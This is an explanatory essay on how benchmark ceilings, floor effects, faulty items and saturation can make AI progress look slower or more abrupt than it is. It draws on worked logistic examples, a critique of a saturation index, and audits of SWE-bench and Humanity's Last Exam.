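# How benchmark ceilings can make AI progress look slower than it is

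## How AI progress is measured, and why a bounded test distorts it

Researchers measure AI progress mostly by giving each new model the tests that earlier models took and comparing the results. Almost every test has an upper limit. A model cannot score above 100%, and researchers cannot observe it completing a task longer than the longest one in the test. As models approach the limit, the gaps between their results narrow and a chart of the results flattens, even if the models are improving as fast as ever.

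### Benchmarks, the frontier and the rate of progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, on which researchers score AI models. The score is usually the share of items that a model gets right. Benchmarks differ widely in difficulty. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems in arithmetic, while OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI.

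Analysts turn such results into a history by plotting the frontier, the best result any model had reached by each date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) does this for 14 benchmarks, using 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025. In Epoch AI's table, the frontier on OTIS Mock AIME rose from 1% in March 2023 to 7% in April 2024, 47% in September 2024, 73% in December 2024, 84% in April 2025 and 91% in August 2025. The frontier cannot fall, because a weak new model does not lower the record. Any trouble in the field therefore appears as a line that rises slowly or stays level.

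The rate of progress is the slope of that line, the rise in the frontier divided by the time it took. On OTIS Mock AIME the frontier gained 26 points in about three months at the end of 2024 and then 18 points over nearly eight months. Claims that AI is speeding up or stalling compare two slopes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made such a comparison in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how fast the AI company Anthropic was improving its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that it might exaggerate the real improvement.

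### Three kinds of measure

A score on a single test is the simplest measure of progress. Its meaning is clear because anyone can look at the test items, but it is informative only for models of roughly the right ability. GPT-4's two scores show that in early 2023 GSM8K was nearly too easy to measure further improvement, while OTIS Mock AIME was far too hard to measure any.

A composite index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, so that easy tests cover older models and hard tests cover newer ones. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026 (Epoch AI, *Overview*). Epoch AI estimates the models' capability and the benchmarks' difficulty together, using results from models that took several of the same tests. It sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's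 GPT-5, from August 2025. The index has no maximum score, although each of its benchmarks does. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure describes how hard the tasks are, and GPT-5 may finish them much faster. Because horizons have grown roughly exponentially, researchers state their growth as a doubling time. The suite's longest tasks limit the horizons it can measure.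 From May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time, and in November it added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### From capability to score

Why a limit bends the line is easiest to see with a formula for the score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this one:

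s = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here s is the score, between 0 and 1. C is the model's capability, the underlying ability that the score is supposed to reflect, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The score approaches 100% as C rises far above D and is near 0% when C is far below D, so the graph of score against capability is S-shaped. Ho and colleagues chose this curve because it is simple and because scores tend to follow an S when plotted against time or computing power. They concede that no single number captures everything a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires understanding images.

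The slope α reflects how widely the items vary in difficulty. The curve is steep when all the items are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The steeper test separates similar models better but reaches its ceiling sooner.

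Rearranging the formula gives ln(s/(1 − s)) = α(C − D), where the left-hand side is the logit of the score, or the logarithm of the odds of success. Unlike the score, the logit rises linearly with capability. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% about 2.2, and 99% about 4.6.

Now suppose that capability rises steadily, at v units a year. The quantity inside σ then grows at αv a year, and the derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the chain rule gives the speed at which the score moves:

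ds/dt = α · v · s(1 − s)

The formula multiplies the pace of progress v by s(1 − s), which depends on the model's current score s. This factor is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. The same pace of progress therefore raises the score about 25 times as fast at 50% as at 99%.

### One logit every quarter

Take a frontier that gains exactly one logit each quarter, without any change of pace, and starts at a logit of −3.

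| Quarter | Logit | Score | Gain on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 7 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 8 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that progress sped up in the first year and slowed sharply in the second. The last quarterly gain is an eighth of the largest one, even though the models improved by the same amount every quarter.

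The left end of the table is near the floor, the lowest score the test can show, where a weak model and a considerably stronger one get similar scores. The right end is near the ceiling, the highest score the test can show, where strong models of differing ability get similar scores. The drop in quarterly gains from 23 points to 3 is a spurious slowdown, a fall in the measured rate of progress caused by the test rather than the models.

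Real tests often have tighter limits than 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that a model guessing at random on four-option questions scores about 25%, and that faulty questions, such as those with wrong answer keys, can hold every model below 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* estimates such ceilings from frontier scores over time. Its best-fitting curves level off at 94% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and at 92% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These estimates are fragile. On MMLU, an S-shaped curve fitted barely better than a straight line, and the same procedure put the limit for the programming benchmark HumanEval at an impossible 104%.

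An analyst who tries to undo the distortion by converting scores to logits needs to know where the ceiling is. If the imaginary test had a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 94%, the scores in the last two quarters would be 90.7% and 92.8%. An analyst who assumed limits of 0% and 100% would compute a gain of about 0.27 logits between them instead of one, so progress would still falsely appear to slow.

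The slowdown on OTIS Mock AIME is at least partly of this kind. The best score rose by about 8 percentage points a month from September to December 2024, and by a little over 2 a month from then until August 2025. Measured in logits, the pace roughly halved, from 0.35 a month to 0.17. But the ECI values of the three OpenAI models that held the record on those dates, o1-mini, o1 and GPT-5, rose by about 1.3 points a month in the first period and 1.1 in the second. The shape of the curve therefore explains much of the apparent drop, but not all of it. The rest may come from faulty items, or from o1 being better at competition mathematics than at other things. The comparison is also not fully independent, because OTIS Mock AIME is one of the benchmarks in the ECI.

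### What "steady" assumes

The example assumes that every unit of capability is the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has this property. He says we would need such a measure to claim that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, because each step on the scale must mean an equal amount of "better", as each degree Celsius means an equal amount of warmth. If he is right, the logit is a convenient choice of axis, and "steady progress" means only that progress is steady on that axis.

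Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. He found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold.

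Ho and colleagues, however, found that their capability estimates predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons well (R² = 0.85), although the estimates came from benchmark scores and contained no information about task length. Two such different scales would be unlikely to agree so closely if both were arbitrary. This does not answer Lewis's objection, since both could depart from "true" capability in the same way. It does suggest that the S-curve's axis is reasonable for comparing rates of progress, which is nearly all the argument about ceilings requires. Lewis's objection applies equally to anyone who infers a slowdown directly from percentages, which are a worse scale near their limits.

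### What a ceiling takes away

Suppose the imaginary frontier has reached 98.2%. Next quarter, the score will stay at 98.2% if progress stops, rise to 99.3% if progress continues at one logit a quarter, and rise to 99.8% if that rate doubles. On a 100-item benchmark, the difference between a halt and a doubling would be only one or two answers. From a starting score of 50%, the same three scenarios would give 50%, 73% and 88%.

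Flat scores near a benchmark's ceiling are weak evidence that progress has stalled, but they don't show that it continued. Evidence that models kept improving has to come from another measure with room left at the top.

The online post *a benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that works only within a certain range. To calculate the loss of precision, it divides the noise in a score by the slope of the S-curve, which gives the uncertainty about capability. In its example, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, would place a model at an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. The uncertainty grows about fivefold because the slope is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the score, and s(1 − s) falls from 0.25 to 0.0475. This probably overstates the loss, since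 the calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere and, as the post acknowledges, they vary less near the ends. Epoch AI's own model assumes that the noise is proportional to the square root of s(1 − s), which makes the uncertainty grow by a factor of about 2.3.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how improving models exhaust the easy items first, so the share of items that still separate one model from another shrinks as a benchmark ages. METR has had the same problem with its tasks. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models because they succeeded on most of its tasks.

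It can be hard to tell why high scores cluster. Many leading models scored in the high 80s on MMLU, a few points apart, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says it is unclear whether the models had converged in ability or their developers had optimised them towards the same target. If some of the test questions were in the training data, the scores would also overstate what the models could do. Leading models would then have reached the ceiling sooner than their capability alone would have allowed, and the earlier rise in scores would be as doubtful a measure of progress as the later flattening.

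## When a benchmark is saturated

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer helps them measure the best models. They use at least three criteria, which can give different results for the same test.

### Three definitions

Under one criterion, a benchmark is saturated once models score as well as people. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rejects this criterion because researchers often lack reliable human scores, and because a test can still distinguish between models that all outscore people. The human score can also fall anywhere on the S-curve. If people average 60% on a test, a model that matches them is near the steepest part of the curve.

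Another criterion is a score close to 100%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions across many academic subjects, uses "saturation" in this sense. The criterion fails when faulty questions lower the highest achievable score. If a tenth of the questions have wrong answer keys, someone waiting for 99% would never call the test saturated.

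Akhtar and colleagues propose a third criterion, that a benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models. Formally, the top models' scores must be statistically alike and close to the highest score the test allows. If the scores are alike but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated. This may happen because the models share a weakness or because the test is too noisy to show their differences. Stagnation can end. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, where leading models' scores spread out again after developers changed how they built the models.

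Flat scores mean little on a saturated benchmark, but on a stagnated one, where scores still had room to rise, they are some evidence of a real slowdown in that skill.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues quantified the third criterion for 60 text-based benchmarks. To choose them, they reviewed 61 evaluation reports published by large AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025. They found 190 benchmarks in these reports and kept only those that appeared in at least five reports and met other conditions, such as having an up-to-date public leaderboard. They then added others to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. Twenty-three annotators recorded each benchmark's properties and top five scores.

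The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise one would expect in that gap. Write s₁ and s₅ for the two scores and n for the number of items:

E = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / E

index = exp(−R²)

E is the standard error of the gap, roughly the size of difference that chance alone would produce. R is the gap divided by E. The index is 1 when all five scores are equal, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to E. Akhtar and colleagues label values of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

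This formula divides by the square root of n, whereas the textbook formula divides by n, so a test with 10,000 items counts as though it had 100. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because the benchmarks in the sample run from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they wanted to stop the largest tests from looking unsaturated merely because of their size.

Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test of 10,000 items. Then E = √[(0.09 + 0.1056)/100], which is about 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. The gap of 2 points gives R ≈ 0.45, and the index is exp(−0.20) ≈ 0.82. The benchmark therefore counts as highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues give five real cases:

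| Benchmark | Items | Gap, best to fifth (points) | Standard error (points) | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
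| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 1.23 | 0.22 |

### Which benchmarks saturate

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 55% of those more than five years old and 43% of those less than two years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors in a regression on all the recorded properties.

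Several popular safeguards against saturation made no reliable difference. Benchmarks with private test sets, which developers cannot train on directly, were about as saturated as public ones. Tests with free-form answers did no better than multiple-choice tests. Multilingual benchmarks appeared less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of a similar age.

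The null results differ in strength. The comparison of answer formats uses 31 open-ended and 28 closed-ended tests, which is a reasonable basis for saying that format matters little. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so even a considerable benefit from keeping benchmarks private could have gone unnoticed.

The effect of test size is partly built into the index, because n appears in the formula. Scores of 90% and 88% give an index of 0.98 on a 100-item test and 0.52 on a 100,000-item test. This is not an error, because a larger test measures small differences more precisely, but it means the regression was almost certain to find an effect of test size.

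Akhtar and colleagues suspect that age matters because developers gradually optimise their models against any test that stays fixed, though they say their data cannot establish the cause. Rising capability would produce the same pattern without this optimisation. A benchmark from 2019 was designed to be difficult for the models of that time, and models have improved over the six years since. The regression did not include benchmark difficulty, so it cannot be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

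### How the index departs from its own definition

The definition has two conditions, but the formula tests only one. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best observed score as the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. The leading models on LiveBench scored about 79%, leaving about a fifth of the marks to gain, while those on MATH-500 scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Yet LiveBench has the higher index. Akhtar and colleagues interpret LiveBench as a case of stagnation, but they had to look at the scores to tell, because the index puts it in the same category as MATH-500.

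The index rises as models approach a benchmark's ceiling, as intended, but it also rises when the leading models become more alike. Two models that score 90% and 88% are about 0.2 logits apart. If they stayed that far apart on an easier or harder 10,000-item test, the index would be 0.59 where the better model scored 50%, 0.82 where it scored 90%, and 0.98 where it scored 99%. A smaller gap between the models can also produce a high index. Scores of 50% and 48% on a test of that length give 0.92, although half the items remain unsolved. A high index alone therefore doesn't show whether progress has stalled or the models are near the benchmark's ceiling.

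Another problem is that the index measures how close the leading models are to one another on one date, whereas measuring a slowdown requires comparing dates. Imagine that the best and fifth-best models score 60% and 58% on a 10,000-item test, and that a year later their successors score 80% and 78%. The index is 0.92 in the first year and 0.89 in the second. Both values indicate that the test is badly saturated, even though the frontier gained 20 points over that year.

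The headline count of 29 also depends on the choice of exponent. In the worked example, the textbook formula gives an R of about 4.5 and an index of practically zero, while a formula that ignores the number of items gives an index of 0.998. Akhtar and colleagues tried both alternatives on their data. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88, but only 18% and 23% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

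The square root also inflates the estimated noise. Akhtar and colleagues propose treating models as statistically alike when the gap between them is below 1.96 standard errors. By that rule, even the top five models on Humanity's Last Exam are indistinguishable, since R is 1.23, yet the paper describes this benchmark as strongly discriminating. The description is more sensible than the rule's result, because the textbook formula would give a standard error of about 1.3 points, against a gap of 11.4.

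One way to supply the missing condition is to read the index alongside the best score. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which applies the same index and adds seven benchmarks of writing and conversation, does this. An index of 0.92 with a best score of 99% suggests saturation, while an index of 0.99 with a best score of 79% suggests stagnation. This can still mislead, because a test with a best score of 79% may have a ceiling of 80%.

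### Ceilings made by faulty items

Faulty items can create such a hidden ceiling, and the S-curve needs one more term to allow for them. Let e be the share of items that every model fails. Then

score = (1 − e) · σ(α(C − D))

As capability C grows, σ approaches 1 and the score approaches 1 − e. For steady progress of v units a year, the speed of the score s becomes

ds/dt = α · v · s · (1 − s/(1 − e))

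With e = 0, this is the formula for a fault-free test. With e = 0.1 and a score of 85%, the part of the formula that depends on the score is 0.047 instead of 0.128, so the score rises 37% as fast as it would without the faulty items. Only 5 of the 15 points that appear to remain are attainable.

For example, the fitted ceiling of 94% on MMLU corresponds to an e of about 6%. That figure comes from the shape of a curve, and only people who read the questions can confirm it. Gema and colleagues, who did not create MMLU, checked its questions for errors and produced a corrected version, MMLU-Redux. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites that work among the evidence that systematic labelling errors can change how models rank.

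An audit's error rate covers all the items that auditors find flawed, while e covers only the items that no model can pass. Models get some flawed items right anyway, by luck, by guessing what the examiner wanted or by having seen the answer. Two audits of programming benchmarks show how far apart the two numbers can be.

### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it must write a fix. The fix counts only if it passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier version and discard the defective ones.

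By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the dataset were responsible. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The largest group, 35.5% of those audited, had tests that required details the problem never mentioned. In one, the tests import a function by a specific name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features the description didn't include.

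OpenAI examined only the problems on which its model struggled, so the 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of them, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score of 80.9%.

The true ceiling must be higher than that. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, apparently because it had learned about the software from its training data. In its written reasoning on one task, it mentioned a parameter from a later release of the program. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the problem statement did not mention it. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. If the 31 problems are among the 82 flawed ones, a more realistic ceiling is about 90%.

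The measured pace of progress depends on the assumed ceiling. Going from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 logits if the ceiling is 100%, 0.59 if it is 89.8%, and 1.25 if it is 83.6%. The same six months of scores could therefore reflect rates of progress that differ by a factor of more than three. Even if the right ceiling were known, the rate would still be uncertain, because part of the gain may have come from memorised answers.

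This audit was not independent, because OpenAI built the benchmark and sells models whose scores look better if the failures are due to flaws in the test. But the audit also exposed defects in OpenAI's own earlier work and cast doubt on its models' successes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

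If every model failed those 30%, no score could exceed 70%. A score of 80.3% means that e is at most 19.7%, so models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. One reason is that some flaws make a task easier. In 9.4% of the tasks, the fault the engineers named most often was tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes through. Such tests raise scores instead of capping them. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find such faults because it looked only at problems that a model had often failed.

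*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, had reached a similar verdict months earlier, the day after OpenAI's recommendation. It checked 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from Anthropic's Claude, and the most common problem was tests that were too lenient. One task requires letting users register without an email address, but its tests always supply one. Another task's tests require the output of a known bug, so a model that follows the instructions fails. A commenter who examined the full set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The score of 80.3% rules out the upper part of that range, unless the model passed some of the unsolvable tasks from memory. Both checks had fewer people than OpenAI's, but the post's random sample could reveal lenient tests as well as strict ones.

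Others lost confidence in SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, dropped the benchmark from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Humanity's Last Exam

To keep Humanity's Last Exam hard, Phan and colleagues rejected questions that existing models answered correctly, which made wrong answer keys more likely. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter then removes that 80% but almost none of the faulty questions, so about 21% of the remaining questions have wrong keys.

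FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its agent and subject experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around half, with the rest open to interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check its accuracy fully. The audit was independent of the exam's creators, although its result also advertised FutureHouse's agent.

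Scale AI, which developed the exam with the Center for AI Safety, ran its own check in response and found a lower error rate of 18%, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, another LessWrong post. Scale AI was checking its own exam, so its figure deserves some caution. Neither figure is an error rate for all 2,500 questions, because FutureHouse covered only two subjects, and new research in those subjects can overturn accepted answers.

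Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba tried to repair the whole exam. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many of the corrections changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scoring, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. The team was independent of the exam's creators, but it tested Alibaba's own Qwen models alongside competitors' models.

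Most models gained 7 to 10 points on the corrected exam, with gains of 30 to 40 points on the items where the team had changed the question or the answer. The models had still scored between 8% and 20% on those flawed items before the repair, so e was again smaller than the flawed share.

These results also cast doubt on the ceiling formula's assumption that faulty items are otherwise typical of the benchmark. If they were, repairing them should help the strongest models most, because those models would get more of the repaired items right. Instead, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest original score, gained 7.8 points (from 40.4% to 48.2%), while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5 points (from 24.9% to 36.4%). On the repaired items alone, all the models scored between 43% and 52%, and each did better there than on the corrected exam as a whole. The faulty questions were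 apparently easier than the sound ones, as one would expect if many of them had entered the exam only because their answer keys were wrong.

Another explanation is that the way errors were found tends to make the repaired questions look easy. Zhai and colleagues had AI models attempt every question eight times and used disagreements with the official answer as one sign of an error. Experts made the final decisions, but this procedure finds mistakes most readily where models already have the right answer. The exam's real ceiling is also still unknown, because 689 of its questions (28%) remain uncertain.

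## Floor effects: why hard new tests read near zero and then jump

When a benchmark saturates, researchers write a harder one, and the best models usually start close to zero on it. The top score stays low for a while and then climbs steeply, which can look like a stall followed by a breakthrough. Four benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026 began this way.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later best scores |
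|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% (OpenAI's o1, early 2025) | 26.6% (February 2025), 48.4% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 48% (May 2026), 97.6% (September 2026, corrected set) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 30.16% (July 2026), 62.7% (September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small games without instructions. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs both. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark.

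Scores on a hard new test can stay near zero and then jump even if models improve at a constant pace. This can happen because the lower end of the S-curve is flat, because the test uses questions that current models had failed, or because the scoring gives no partial credit.

### The flat lower end of the curve

Going from 0.5% to 5% on a test takes an improvement of about 2.3 logits, and going from 5% to 50% takes about 2.9. The two steps are similar gains in capability, but the first adds 4.5 points to the score and the second adds 45. As an extreme case, Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

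Floor effects are even worse on small tests. Tier 4 had 50 problems at its launch, so each was worth 2 percentage points. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem would score zero about 36% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance would do so about 95% of the time. Those two models are about 3 logits apart, the same gap as between a model at 5% and one at 50%.

The flat part also misleads forecasters. Ho and colleagues suspect they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them. Scores between 0% and 3% fit many different S-curves, and a forecaster who overestimates a benchmark's difficulty will expect the steep part too late.

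The logistic curve alone can make steady progress look like a slow start followed by a jump. On ARC-AGI-2, scores rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months, a gain of 6 logits. If that gain had been perfectly steady in logits, the score would have been 10% in August 2025, 29% in November, 59% in February 2026 and 84% in May.

That pace was also roughly in line with general progress. The ECI record rose by about 1.6 points a month between August 2025 and November 2026. If ARC-AGI-2 has the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, 14 months of ECI growth at that rate would have taken the record from 3% to about 79%. A modestly steeper curve would explain the rest of the rise.

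Special preparation may account for some of it instead. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it believes frontier models had trained, "either incidentally or intentionally", on very many puzzles resembling those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A developer could have a model invent puzzles and try to solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. As evidence, the foundation cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the benchmark's code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, which is unsurprising for a benchmark with public examples, but not that it had trained on the scale the foundation suspects.

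### Questions chosen because models failed them

Anything selected for an extreme result tends to give a less extreme one when measured again, an effect called regression to the mean. It affects any benchmark whose creators keep only the questions that current models got wrong, as Phan and colleagues did for Humanity's Last Exam.

Contributors to the exam had to try each question on several models before submitting it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also attempted those without images. A question that required a written answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. The published exam has 2,500 questions.

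Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions. Model A can answer 300 of them. Model B is equally capable and can also answer 300, including 150 that A can answer. The contributors test only A and delete the 300 questions it answers. On the remaining 700, A scores 0% and B scores 21%. If B comes out a month after A, the record score jumps by 21 points even though B is no more capable than A.

The filter also exaggerates real gains. If a successor to A can answer 400 of the original questions, including 250 of the 300 that A could answer, the score rises from 30% to 40% on the full set but from 0% to 21% on the filtered set.

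Luck adds to the effect. If A answers some questions correctly half the time, it will fail some of them by chance during the filtering and get some of those right on a second attempt. Phan and colleagues partly explain the models' non-zero scores this way, and warn that small movements near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options, so a model that guessed at random on those and failed everything else could score up to about 5%. At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%. The filter had lowered these scores by favouring questions with wrong options that attract models.

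Comparing o1, which was used to filter the questions, with o3-mini, which was not, gives a rough idea of how much the filter lowered scores. Ho and colleagues estimate almost identical general capability for the two, at 2.28 and 2.29 on their scale. On the exam's text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8% and o3-mini 13.4%. This 5.6-point gap probably overstates the filter's effect, because the filter alone should have lowered o1's scores in most subjects, but o3-mini was far ahead in mathematics (18.6% to 7.4%) and physics and behind in chemistry and the humanities. DeepSeek-R1, which was also not used in the filter, scored only 8.5%.

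By 12 February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had the best score, 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Question selection therefore explains perhaps 6 of the roughly 40 points gained since o1. It explains none of the gains between models that weren't used to filter the questions, unless the earlier model shared the weaknesses of those that were.

The rest of the rise was fairly gradual. Scores rose from o3-mini's 13.4% to 48.4% in about a year, a gain of 1.8 logits, which is less than a third of the gain on ARC-AGI-2 in 14 months. The exam covers more than a hundred subjects, and its questions probably vary more in difficulty, which makes the curve shallower and the jump smaller. The most abrupt step came in February 2025, when OpenAI's deep research agent scored 26.6%, against roughly 9% for the previous leaders (Fortune, 2025). That agent can spend up to half an hour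 gathering and combining information, so the step reflects this added research ability as well as a better model.

### All-or-nothing scoring and the dispute over emergence

Most hard benchmarks give no credit for a nearly correct answer. For example, a problem might require 30 correct steps, and a model's chance of error on each step might halve at regular intervals.

| Chance of error per step | Chance of solving the problem |
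|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 2.5% | 47% |
| 1.25% | 69% |
| 0.63% | 83% |

The model becomes more reliable at a constant rate, but the first halving adds only about 4 points to its score and the third adds 26.

Researchers debated this effect in relation to model size before it became an issue for the timing of progress. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, published in 2022 by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. For instance, smaller versions of GPT-3 could barely do three-digit arithmetic, but performance improved sharply at 13 billion parameters, a change that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that strict scoring could hide gradual improvement, and they found that a finer measure, the probability that models assigned to the right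 answers, often improved while the score stayed flat.

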